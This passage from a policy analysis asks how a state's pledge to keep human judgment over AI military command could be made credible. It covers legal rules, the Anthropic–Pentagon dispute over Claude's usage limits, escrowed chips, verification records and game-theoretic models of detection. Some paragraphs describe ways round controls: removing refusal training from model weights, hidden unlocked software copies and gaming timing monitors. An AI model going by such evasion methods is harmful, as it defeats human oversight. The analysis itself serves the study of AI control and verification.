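Under all these measures, a government can still withdraw from the pledge openly, or keep it on paper and secretly break it. The government loses something either way. B should care most about how much the government loses by breaking the pledge secretly, because B itself loses 12 from a hidden breach and only 4 from an open withdrawal with enough notice.

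A heavy penalty for open withdrawal can do harm. Suppose a new government in A wants AI command. It expects a payoff of 2 from an open contest. Secret deference would bring it 10, minus 9 for getting round the measure, leaving 1. If withdrawal carries no penalty, this government withdraws. A penalty of 3 would reduce its payoff from withdrawal to −1, so it would cheat instead, and B would lose 12 rather than 4. A good measure greatly reduces the gain from secret evasion and lets a government that has changed its mind leave with a modest penalty and enough notice for B to respond.

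### Directives, statutes and treaties

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

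The department's leaders can rewrite such a rule without asking anyone outside the executive branch. Policy of this kind can change quickly. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered by memorandum that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". That order was public, but a secretary could hide a change by granting a classified exception.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons rather than staff work, so officers who let software choose their campaign plan would not violate it. Patell and Guest suggest updating it as a signal of restraint, but warn that rivals might conclude from the update that the United States had discovered new AI capabilities. A directive is more useful inside a government that sincerely wants to keep human judgment, because the government can discipline officers who start approving the software's plans as a matter of routine.

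Congress can bind the department more firmly, though so far it has done little. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision carries no penalty and does not prevent an AI system from shaping the president's decision. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a stronger rule that would have banned spending federal money on nuclear launches by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Officials who knowingly break a spending ban can face criminal charges, but the bill did not become law.

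A president normally needs a vote in both houses to repeal a statute, and B can watch that vote. Reading the statute narrowly is often easier. Patell and Guest give examples from the law on war powers, which limits how long a president can continue hostilities without Congress. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities". A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Patell and Guest note that a strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no service members and last less than a week. A statute on human command would invite similar arguments. If it forbade AI "decisions", a government could describe every output of its software as a recommendation.

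Secrecy rules make such readings harder to challenge. For the most sensitive weapons programmes, the defence secretary can restrict some information to the leaders of the congressional defence and intelligence committees and a few of their staff. Patell and Guest propose banning this for AI-derived programmes. If Congress banned it for command software, more people could notice a breach, although they would have no duty to tell B.

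| Rule | Who can end it openly | Notice B would get | A cheap way round it in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Possibly none | A waiver or classified exception |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Usually weeks or months of public debate | A narrow reading, applied inside a programme few legislators can see |
| Treaty | In recent US practice, the president alone | Often three months to a year | A breach, followed by denial |

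Unlike either of the domestic rules, a treaty gives B a legal right to have the promise kept. But a government that wants to escape a treaty may still break it secretly instead of withdrawing openly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and allowed either side to leave on six months' notice. Russian leaders complained openly about the treaty in 2007 but did not withdraw. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice only in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

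If the American account is right, Russia got the missile it wanted while the United States stayed bound for several more years. If Russia had openly left the treaty, the United States would have been free after six months and Europe would have blamed Russia. An opportunistic state bound by a treaty on human command would face much the same choice, and could hide a breach far more easily than Russia could hide a missile test.

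### The dispute over Claude

A company that sells AI to an army can set limits on its use. The most prominent test of this began when Anthropic, an American company, refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude AI models for every lawful purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what the two sides wrote to each other and which facts they accept.

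American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department told the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

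Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department insisted that no vendor should have a veto over military operations. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

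Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Department of Defense and some other agencies six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave the department's reasons in a memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change how it behaved in the middle of a war, and that the company had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a December meeting, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government no longer relies on the claim that the company can.

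The government had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged their use in different courts. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation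 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she believed the statute does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

The government may choose another supplier, as Judge Lin said explicitly, and the other ruling is compatible with this. For the pledge, that matters more than the courts' disagreement, because it means a supplier's limit can make a state lose at most what it would lose by switching. That loss is real. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" even as he threatened the company, and on 4 March, two days after his memorandum, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. But an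 opportunist that lost 2 through worse software during the changeover would still gain 8 from secret deference.

Breaking the limits in secret would have been even easier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on defence work were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the department typed into Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only if somebody told it. The limits also left out most of what the pledge covers, since a military staff could probably have approved every campaign plan Claude recommended without breaking them.

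Anthropic's dispute with the department gives other suppliers reason to ask fewer questions about what an army does with their products, which would leave them less able to raise the alarm. One of Michael's complaints was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation. He later traced this to a remark by one executive to another software vendor. Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

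B should also be careful not to infer from the department's refusal that it wants to defer to AI. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argues that a vendor's power to withhold access to critical technology, or set conditions on it, is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. A government could hold that view without wanting to defer to AI. B can reasonably conclude that a private company's terms will not restrain a state that objects to them, and that a state that builds its own models will not face such terms.

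### Who holds the code

In 1960 American legislators visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with little but a lone American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for such weapons. Nobody can arm a weapon fitted with one without the right code. The locks let the United States leave bombs beside allied pilots who could not use them without American consent.

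Patell and Guest cite the code locks on American bombs as evidence that a state can credibly lock some weapons. They add that the locks restrain individuals but don't prevent the military as a whole from firing. The American government holds the codes, so the locks never stop it from using the bombs.

A similar lock could keep command software from transmitting an order until a commander had entered a personal code, so a junior officer could not switch the system to automatic without permission. This would give a sincere government some protection against its own staff. But an opportunistic government could hand out the codes freely, and a tired commander could enter his all day without reading the orders. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had for years set the launch locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not slow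 a launch. The Air Force denies it. Whoever is right, officers who value speed have a motive to make a lock ineffective, and targeting staffs value speed highly.

Another country held the code for the bombs in Europe, which suggests a stricter design. A could let a neutral state hold the code that switches its command software from giving advice to issuing orders. A would keep control of its weapons, since its officers could still fight in the ordinary way. If its leaders wanted automatic command, they would have to ask for the code, which would amount to open withdrawal, or secretly install an unlocked copy of the software.

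### Property held abroad

The two remaining penalties, confiscation and automatic punishment, need more elaborate arrangements. Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would accept them today, because it would have to give up part of its sovereignty. They discuss both penalties as options for a time when the danger of war might justify drastic steps.

In escrow, a third party holds A's deposit and returns it only if A keeps its word. The deposit must be worth at least as much to A as what it would gain by cheating, and it must keep that value until A no longer has a reason to cheat, so the release date is hard to set.

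Suppose A deposits 12 and will recover all of it in five years. If A is an opportunist, cheating today leaves it with −2. If it values a payoff nine tenths as much for each year of delay, waiting until the deposit comes back and then cheating is worth about 5.9 to it now. A therefore waits, and B is safe for five years. Patell and Guest think such a window could still be valuable, because the rival could use it to catch up or negotiate.

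Gradual repayment is much worse. If A recovered its 12 in five equal yearly payments, only 9.6 would remain after the first. An opportunist would then cheat in the second year.

Patell and Guest propose a deposit that A never takes back but can keep using. A would house many AI chips in a country it has little control over and run its programs on them remotely. If A broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To back the pledge of human judgment, the chips would have to be civilian, because no general staff would run its war plans on computers in another country.

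But chips lose value as they age. If their value halved every two years, a deposit worth 12 would fall below 10 after little more than six months, so A would have to keep adding new chips. That is a nuisance for an honest state, but a missed delivery would warn B before the penalty became too small. To keep the deposit from mattering less as A grows richer, Patell and Guest suggest raising it as the economy grows, or using something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

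An opportunist could also shrink the penalty before cheating by building spare data centres at home and moving its important work there, until losing the chips abroad would hardly matter. B would therefore have to watch A's total computing capacity as well as the deposit.

Or A could try to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw A attack its rival, so A would have to strike the host and the rival at once. That works less well against a breach of this pledge, because the breach begins without an attack that the host could see, and A might have months to prepare. The host would also have to be willing to confiscate a powerful country's property on disputed evidence, perhaps in the middle of a war.

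In their model, the state loses its deposit if the rival acts early. An agreement could instead protect an honest A by returning the chips if B turned to AI command, so that A would not lose them because B distrusted it. But an opportunistic A would then have a reason to accuse B falsely, and the host would have to judge B's conduct as well as A's.

### Penalties that start without a vote

Governments often hesitate to punish a powerful state. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with this by reversing the effect of a veto. If a participant complained to the UN Security Council of serious non-compliance, the UN's sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions, but not to block them. Patell and Guest treat this "snapback" as a rough precedent for automatic penalties.

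The snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran has a mixed record. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement, but almost all the other Security Council members rejected its claim that it still had the right. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025. The UN restored the sanctions a month later, but Russia and China said the step had no legal force. The procedure prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, though states still had to decide whether to enforce them.

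If B complained that A had broken the pledge, the agreement could require the host to confiscate A's chips after 30 days unless a panel voted to stop it. B would be tempted to complain just to hurt A, so the agreement could also make B post its own deposit, which it would lose if the panel rejected the complaint.

Patell and Guest also imagine a penalty that no human controls: a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when sensors detect that the state has launched a first strike. Routine approval of recommendations would be harder to detect than an attack, because it leaves only office records rather than explosions or radar tracks. Officers could also adapt to whatever the switch measures. For example, if it tripped when their average approval time fell below ten seconds, they could wait eleven seconds before approving each recommendation.

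A false alarm could also blind A's forces during a battle, so B would have a strong motive to fake one. Patell and Guest think that a rival might find it harder to forge a valid signal than to jam a real one, which favours this design a little. The agreement could limit the damage from an error by cutting the power for a week instead of destroying the machines, but this would also weaken the penalty.

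### Limits built into weapons and software

The strongest measures would make cheating impossible, so no penalty would be needed. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler described one example, the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler example is a missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace.

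The missile's task is easier because it only has to detect where it is. An active shield has to detect whether someone has attacked, while both sides have reasons to fool it. During negotiations, each side would also favour whichever test it secretly knew how to fool.

Only part of the pledge is easy to check. A weapon could reject any order that lacked a human officer's cryptographic signature, which is about as simple to check as a location. This would block open delegation to AI. But no weapon could check whether the officer had thought about the order before signing it, so routine approval would continue.

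Designers could instead build a limit into the planning software by training the model to withhold its recommendation until an officer has recorded his own choice, and perhaps not to rank the options at all. But users often find ways to make AI systems do what their developers tried to prevent. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests. An army that runs its own command software would usually have the weights.

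A could also leave the locked system in place and build another without the lock. Patell and Guest raise this difficulty for both weapons and AI models. B would need to know that most of A's weapons carried the limits, or A could attack with the rest. A new missile force takes years to build, whereas A could copy its planning software in an afternoon. Even if hiding and running the copy reduced an opportunist's payoff by 3, it would still gain 7. Banning specialized command software would not help much either, because a general-purpose model that can summarize a staff paper can probably also rank the plans in it.

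A joint limit on speed might do more, because it would reduce the temptation itself. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a treaty requiring all military AI systems to scale back offensive action when fighting escalates too quickly, as measured by such things as the number of combatants and the spread of the front. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could decide what to do during the pause. The idea comes from stock exchanges, which began automatically pausing trading in single shares after a sudden crash in May 2010.

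In the earlier example of a fast campaign, machine speed was worth 14 to an opportunist and its leaders' discretion was worth 4, so it gained 10 by deferring to AI. If pauses cut the value of speed to 7, the gain would fall to 3, and a penalty of 4 could make the opportunist keep its pledge. But the pauses would have to bind both armies, and nobody can halt a battlefield the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. An aggressor might also learn to advance just slowly enough to avoid triggering a pause.

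## Hidden decision processes: how secrecy weakens every penalty

A penalty can be imposed only after someone establishes that A broke its pledge, and most of the calculations so far rest on the assumption that someone would. In practice, investigators may miss a real breach or accuse an honest state, and when both mistakes are possible, a larger penalty may not solve the problem.

### Why a breach leaves so little trace

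An order looks the same from outside whether the commander weighed the software's advice or approved it unread. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that outsiders also cannot easily see an AI system's "cognitive attributes", so a smart weapon may look much like a dumb one. A state could update its software after inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating behaviour that other states can see, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels. But they doubt that a rival could observe limits on AI in nuclear command, and limits on its use by a staff choosing a campaign plan would be just as hard to observe.

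A has little reason to reveal a breach. Missiles deter an attack only if the enemy knows about them, but better decisions help win battles whether or not the enemy knows how A makes them. Secrecy may even make those decisions more valuable, because if B knew that A relied on a particular system, it would look for ways to feed that system false data.

Some outward signs of how a military makes decisions exist. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using targeting software called the Maven Smart System, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. A rival that learned of such a cut might suspect that officers had less time for each target. But the software had also taken over much of the data sorting, so the officers could still have been weighing each decision.

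Even testimony from insiders may not settle the question. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to examine every target independently. *What is Human in Judgment?* concludes from later reporting that the claim about officers having only seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. B could rarely hope for even this much testimony from A's officers.

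### How readily officers defer

Whether officers slide into routine approval depends partly on automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify a target with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

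In May 2025 researchers ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant identified a target, received advice and could then change their answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public.

This is encouraging for a government that sincerely wants its officers to think for themselves. But the cadets took a short survey for a little course credit, without facing an enemy or fatigue, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. They also receive AI training that many serving officers have not had. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that this training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought similar training could work more widely.

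*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An army that improves its software may therefore make its officers less vigilant. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law gives the example of a system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and suggests several responses. With only minutes to decide, commanders could not check the warning and might depend entirely on the machine.

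Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and air defence is one of their case studies. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can be just as deadly. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information. An investigator therefore can't treat an officer's decision to overrule a machine as proof of sound judgment.

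*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that users may expect too much of a technology at first and too little later, before experience brings their trust into line with its performance. Trust that matched performance would be good for safety, but it would not make the pledge easier to check. A well-trained staff with excellent software would approve almost every recommendation because almost all of them would be right, so its log would look much like that of a staff that approved recommendations without reading them.

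### When a larger penalty stops helping

To add these mistakes to the running example, let q be the chance that investigators establish a real breach, and f the chance that they wrongly find an honest state in breach. As before, L is the penalty, G = 10 is what an opportunist gains by secretly deferring to AI, and c = 4 is what A loses if B turns to AI command.

An opportunist that signs and cheats expects G − qL. If it signs and keeps human command, it expects −fL, because investigators may still condemn it by mistake. It therefore keeps its word only if −fL is at least G − qL, or:

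(q − f)L ≥ G

A restrained state never cheats, but it also expects to lose fL if it signs. If it does not sign, B turns to AI command and it loses c. It will therefore sign only if:

fL ≤ c

The first condition requires L to be at least G/(q − f). The second allows it to be no more than c/f. A suitable penalty exists only if the first amount is no larger than the second, which simplifies to:

q/f ≥ 1 + G/c

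With G at 10 and c at 4, the right-hand side is 3.5. No penalty works, however large, unless investigators are at least 3.5 times as likely to condemn a cheat as an honest state.

| q | f | q/f | Smallest penalty that stops the opportunist | Honest state's expected loss | Can the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 40 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 200 | 10 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 111 | 1.1 | Yes |
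| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | None | – | No |

In the first row, a penalty of 40 is just enough to deter the opportunist, and the honest state accepts an expected loss of 2 to avoid losing 4. In the second, investigators catch fewer breaches, so the penalty has to rise to 200. The honest state then refuses to sign, because it would expect to lose 10 to avoid losing 4. In the last row, investigators are as likely to condemn an honest state as a cheat, so keeping the pledge doesn't reduce A's risk of punishment.

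False accusations matter as much as missed breaches. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses a model in which a monitor can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. If f, the chance of a false accusation, were zero, even a 10 percent chance of detection would be enough with a penalty of 100, and an honest state would lose nothing by signing. Assuming no false alarms is more reasonable for warships, which a state either has or does not have, than for what officers were thinking.

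The minimum ratio also rises as AI improves. If G grows from 10 to 25, the minimum becomes 7.25, and the investigators in the first row no longer meet it.

These conditions are a simplified illustration, and nobody has measured q or f for a command staff. They assume that both states know the two probabilities, that the penalty hurts both types equally, and that B trusts A once A signs. They also require the penalty to deter an opportunist completely, although B would tolerate a one-in-three chance of a breach.

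Another simplification, that a restrained government controls its staff, favours the pledge. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that officers slide into routine approval against the government's wishes. With q at 0.30 and f at 0.05, the government's chance of incurring the penalty rises from 5 to 10 percent (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30). With a penalty of 40, it expects to lose 4 and gains nothing by signing.

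### The standard of proof

A stricter standard of proof can help even if it lets more cheats escape. In the table, investigators who catch only 10 percent of breaches can support the pledge if they condemn just 1 percent of honest states. But the penalty must then be very large. In an earlier example, A's leaders valued office at 40, so even certain removal after a proven breach would be far too small a penalty.

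How often investigators report also matters. Suppose that, with q at 0.30 and f at 0.05, they give a verdict every year for ten years, and a single adverse verdict triggers the penalty. Over the ten years, they have a 97 percent chance of condemning a persistent cheat, but also a 40 percent chance of condemning an honest state. The ratio falls from 6 to 2.4. If the penalty required two adverse verdicts, the chances would be about 85 and 9 percent, and the ratio would be almost 10. The two-verdict rule works only if the errors are independent, but a habit of A's staff that misled investigators once would probably mislead them again.

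Better software makes a staff's record less informative. Suppose the software is right 95 percent of the time and a careful officer rejects exactly the recommendations that are wrong. He has a 36 percent chance of approving 20 in a row. If investigators treated such a run as proof of routine approval, they would catch every officer who approves everything, but q/f would be only 2.8. With software that was right 99 percent of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.2. A longer record would help until the opportunist told its officers to reject a few recommendations for show.

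Investigators may also start from suspicion. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence agencies nevertheless concluded in 2002, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. Because Iraq had hidden its programmes well in the past, the agencies were not surprised to find little direct evidence. If investigators treated a clean record as a sign of skilful concealment, an honest A could do little to clear itself.

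### Commitments that a rival sees imperfectly

In the standard theory of commitment, one player gains by acting first because the other sees the action before responding. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this advantage disappears if there is even slight noise in what the second player sees.

A variation on the running example shows why. Suppose A is an opportunist that sets up its command system before B chooses its own, and B receives an intelligence report on A's system that is right 95 percent of the time. If B is certain that A has kept human command, it must dismiss an unfavourable report as a mistake and hold back. But if B always holds back, A can gain 10 by deferring to AI, so B cannot be certain that A has kept human command. If neither side chooses at random, the only stable outcome is that A defers to AI and B turns to AI command.

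van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players leave some choices to chance. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the variation above, A defers to AI only about 3 percent of the time. B always holds back after a favourable report and turns to AI command after about three-quarters of the unfavourable ones. A expects to lose only about 0.15, compared with 4 if B simply distrusted it.

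Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on economics students in Berlin. When 1 percent of signals were wrong, 13 of 20 first movers chose the committed action in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. When 10 percent were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14 over the same rounds. Players seem to have learned that commitment still gave them an advantage, which favours van Damme and Hurkens's prediction.

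Even the noisier of these games gave far clearer signals than the pledge is likely to give. Signals that are right nine times in ten give a q/f of 9. Suppose instead that B's intelligence service detects 30 percent of breaches. Even if B turned to AI command after every unfavourable report, an opportunist that cheated would expect a payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4, or 5.8. It would always cheat unless it faced some further penalty.

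B may also have to pay to observe A. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games even a small cost of observing leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. B has no reason to pay for spies who will only confirm what it already believes, and if B stops observing, A is free to cheat. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when the second player can buy a more precise signal. These results don't support a general conclusion. In practice, B would probably keep spying on A's army for other reasons.

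*The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) examines a first mover who also has private information. This is closer to the pledge, because B does not know A's type. If B thinks some opportunists will cheat despite the penalty, it has reason to take an unfavourable report seriously.

Bagwell's reasoning also raises a problem for a penalty that seems certain to deter everyone. Suppose a neutral country holds A's computer chips as a deposit, and its judges believe that no government would risk losing them by cheating. The judges should then treat any finding of breach as a mistake and return the chips. If A expects this, the deposit no longer deters it. An automatic penalty avoids the problem because nobody reconsiders the finding, but it also punishes honest states that the judges would have spared.

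### Why A may refuse to be watched

A could raise q and lower f by letting B see more of how A's staff works. Coe and Vaynman explain why states often refuse to do this. An arms control agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns for military advantage than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more transparency than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

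In their model, the temptation to cheat does not by itself prevent a deal. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two sides could always find a level of monitoring that supported an agreement, even if it did not make detection certain.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worst when a forbidden activity is small, quick, easy to confuse with a permitted one and close to other secrets. They note that making fissile material takes large, distinctive plants, while a state could turn it into weapons quickly at many military bases. Secret deference to AI is even harder to isolate from other secrets. It takes place in the rooms where A keeps its war plans, and anyone who watched officers weigh a recommendation would also learn what A knew about B and what A feared.

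Suppose that, in the running example, observers inside A's headquarters would raise q to 0.60 and cut f to 0.02. A penalty of just over 17 would then deter an opportunist, and an honest A would expect to lose only about 0.3 through false accusations. But if an honest A lost another 5 because of what B learned from the observers, its total loss would exceed the 4 it was trying to save, so it would turn the observers away.

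Iraq under Saddam Hussein is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after it had given up its weapons, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the regime. The limited inspections it allowed could not convince other governments that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. If an honest A refused to admit observers, B could easily misread A's caution as guilt.

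Successful arms agreements mostly avoided this difficulty. Between the world wars, the great powers limited capital ships, the largest warships, because spies could count them reliably without inspections. Most Cold War agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor from outside. Outside monitoring, such as satellite photography, can't show whether a staff officer has read the plan he is approving.

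### When B knows but cannot say

B may discover a breach and still keep quiet. If it learned of the breach by tapping communications at A's headquarters, publishing the proof could reveal to A which channel to close. Coe and Vaynman call this a disclosure dilemma, building on work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson. Disclosure can also weaken other states' reasons to comply by showing them that someone has already cheated.

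Suppose B's spies could prove 30 percent of breaches, but B withholds the evidence half the time. The chance that a breach is established falls to 15 percent. If false accusations stay at 5 percent, q/f drops from 6 to 3, and no penalty can make the pledge hold. B could still use what it secretly knows to protect itself by switching to AI command, losing 4 instead of 12. But other governments would see only that B had abandoned its restraint, and A could claim to be the injured party.

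B may also want to protect the agreement itself. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to keep negotiations going. The dispute over Russia's banned missile fits this only partly. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Until then, Russia could complain that the accusation was too vague to answer.

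Even if B publishes its evidence, other governments may not believe it. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted Iraqi conversations to the UN Security Council as proof of hidden weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Governments that remember his speech may want more than an intercepted conversation before they punish A.

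## Showing human judgment without exposing command systems

An honest A that keeps observers out of its headquarters can still show B something less revealing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that shows that a state is following agreed rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible on those terms. To support the pledge, whatever A shows must also help investigators tell a cheat from an honest state. In the running example, they must be at least 3.5 times as likely to condemn a cheat as an honest state, so evidence that either could produce equally well doesn't help.

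### Sealed decision records

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way for an army to keep a record secret and still prove later that nobody has altered it. The method relies on a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, so the hash can identify the file without revealing its contents.

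The scheme is for remotely controlled weapons. When an operator attacks, the army saves the commands, the screen contents, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A device calculates the fingerprint of these records and adds the time. It is called a "glass box" because both sides know its hardware and software. Inspectors from a treaty organization collect the fingerprints, while the army keeps the files. Another glass box on the weapon logs the moment of firing, so investigators can check that the command came first.

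Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the organization would ask for selected files some months later, when they no longer matter to the fighting. It could choose them at random or because something looked suspicious. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks.

A headquarters could do the same with its use of AI advice. Suppose one of A's missiles hits a warehouse in B and kills a team of aid workers. B accuses A of letting software choose the target, and A denies it. Four months later a neutral panel asks for the file, calculates its fingerprint and finds that it matches the one the glass box issued on the night of the strike.

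The panel can now be confident that A did not write the file after the complaint. It can also see that someone using a major's code approved the strike before the missile was launched. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, but the video makes an impostor less likely. The file is still consistent with two quite different accounts of what the major did.

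| Entry in the file | If the major judged the strike | If she approved it out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10: the software recommends the warehouse as a target | She knows the site from the day's reports | She has never heard of it |
| 02:11: she opens the software's reasons | She checks them against what she knows | The software accepts no approval until she opens them |
| 02:13: she enters her code | She is satisfied | Her unit's two-minute minimum has passed |

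So the record proves that a person acted, but not that they exercised judgment. It may not even improve the odds for an honest state. Suppose that, without records, investigators establish 10 percent of real breaches and wrongly condemn 5 percent of honest states, a ratio of 2. If records let an honest A refute half of the false charges, the 5 percent falls to 2.5, the ratio rises to 4 and the pledge could hold. But an opportunist whose officers approve everything has files that look just as good. If it uses them to refute half of the true charges, the 10 percent falls to 5 and the ratio returns to 2.

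Gubrud and Altmann set a stricter standard than the pledge does. They would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on any machine assessment. The pledge allows AI advice on targets, but an army that met this standard could hardly use such advice at all.

A could make its records more informative by sealing the officer's own choice before the software displayed its recommendation. If the officer and the software often disagreed at first, and the officer sometimes kept the original choice, a panel would have some evidence of human judgment. An opportunist could defeat this by running a second copy of the software on a screen out of the camera's view and letting the officer copy its answer.

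B also has difficulty checking that A's list of fingerprints is complete. A cannot easily leave out a strike, because B knows from the explosion that a file should exist. But when A decides to move a division north instead of south, or not to attack at all, B has nothing to match against the list. The scheme therefore suits targeting better than campaign plans.

The fingerprints would also give a thief a little more than the "strings of gibberish" that Gubrud and Altmann describe. Each string carries a time, so a thief who stole the collection would learn how often A attacks and at what hours. A could avoid this by depositing a single combined fingerprint for each day's files, though the deposit would then prove only the day. A should also add a long random number to each file, because a rival could otherwise guess the wording of a short order and test the guess against the fingerprint.

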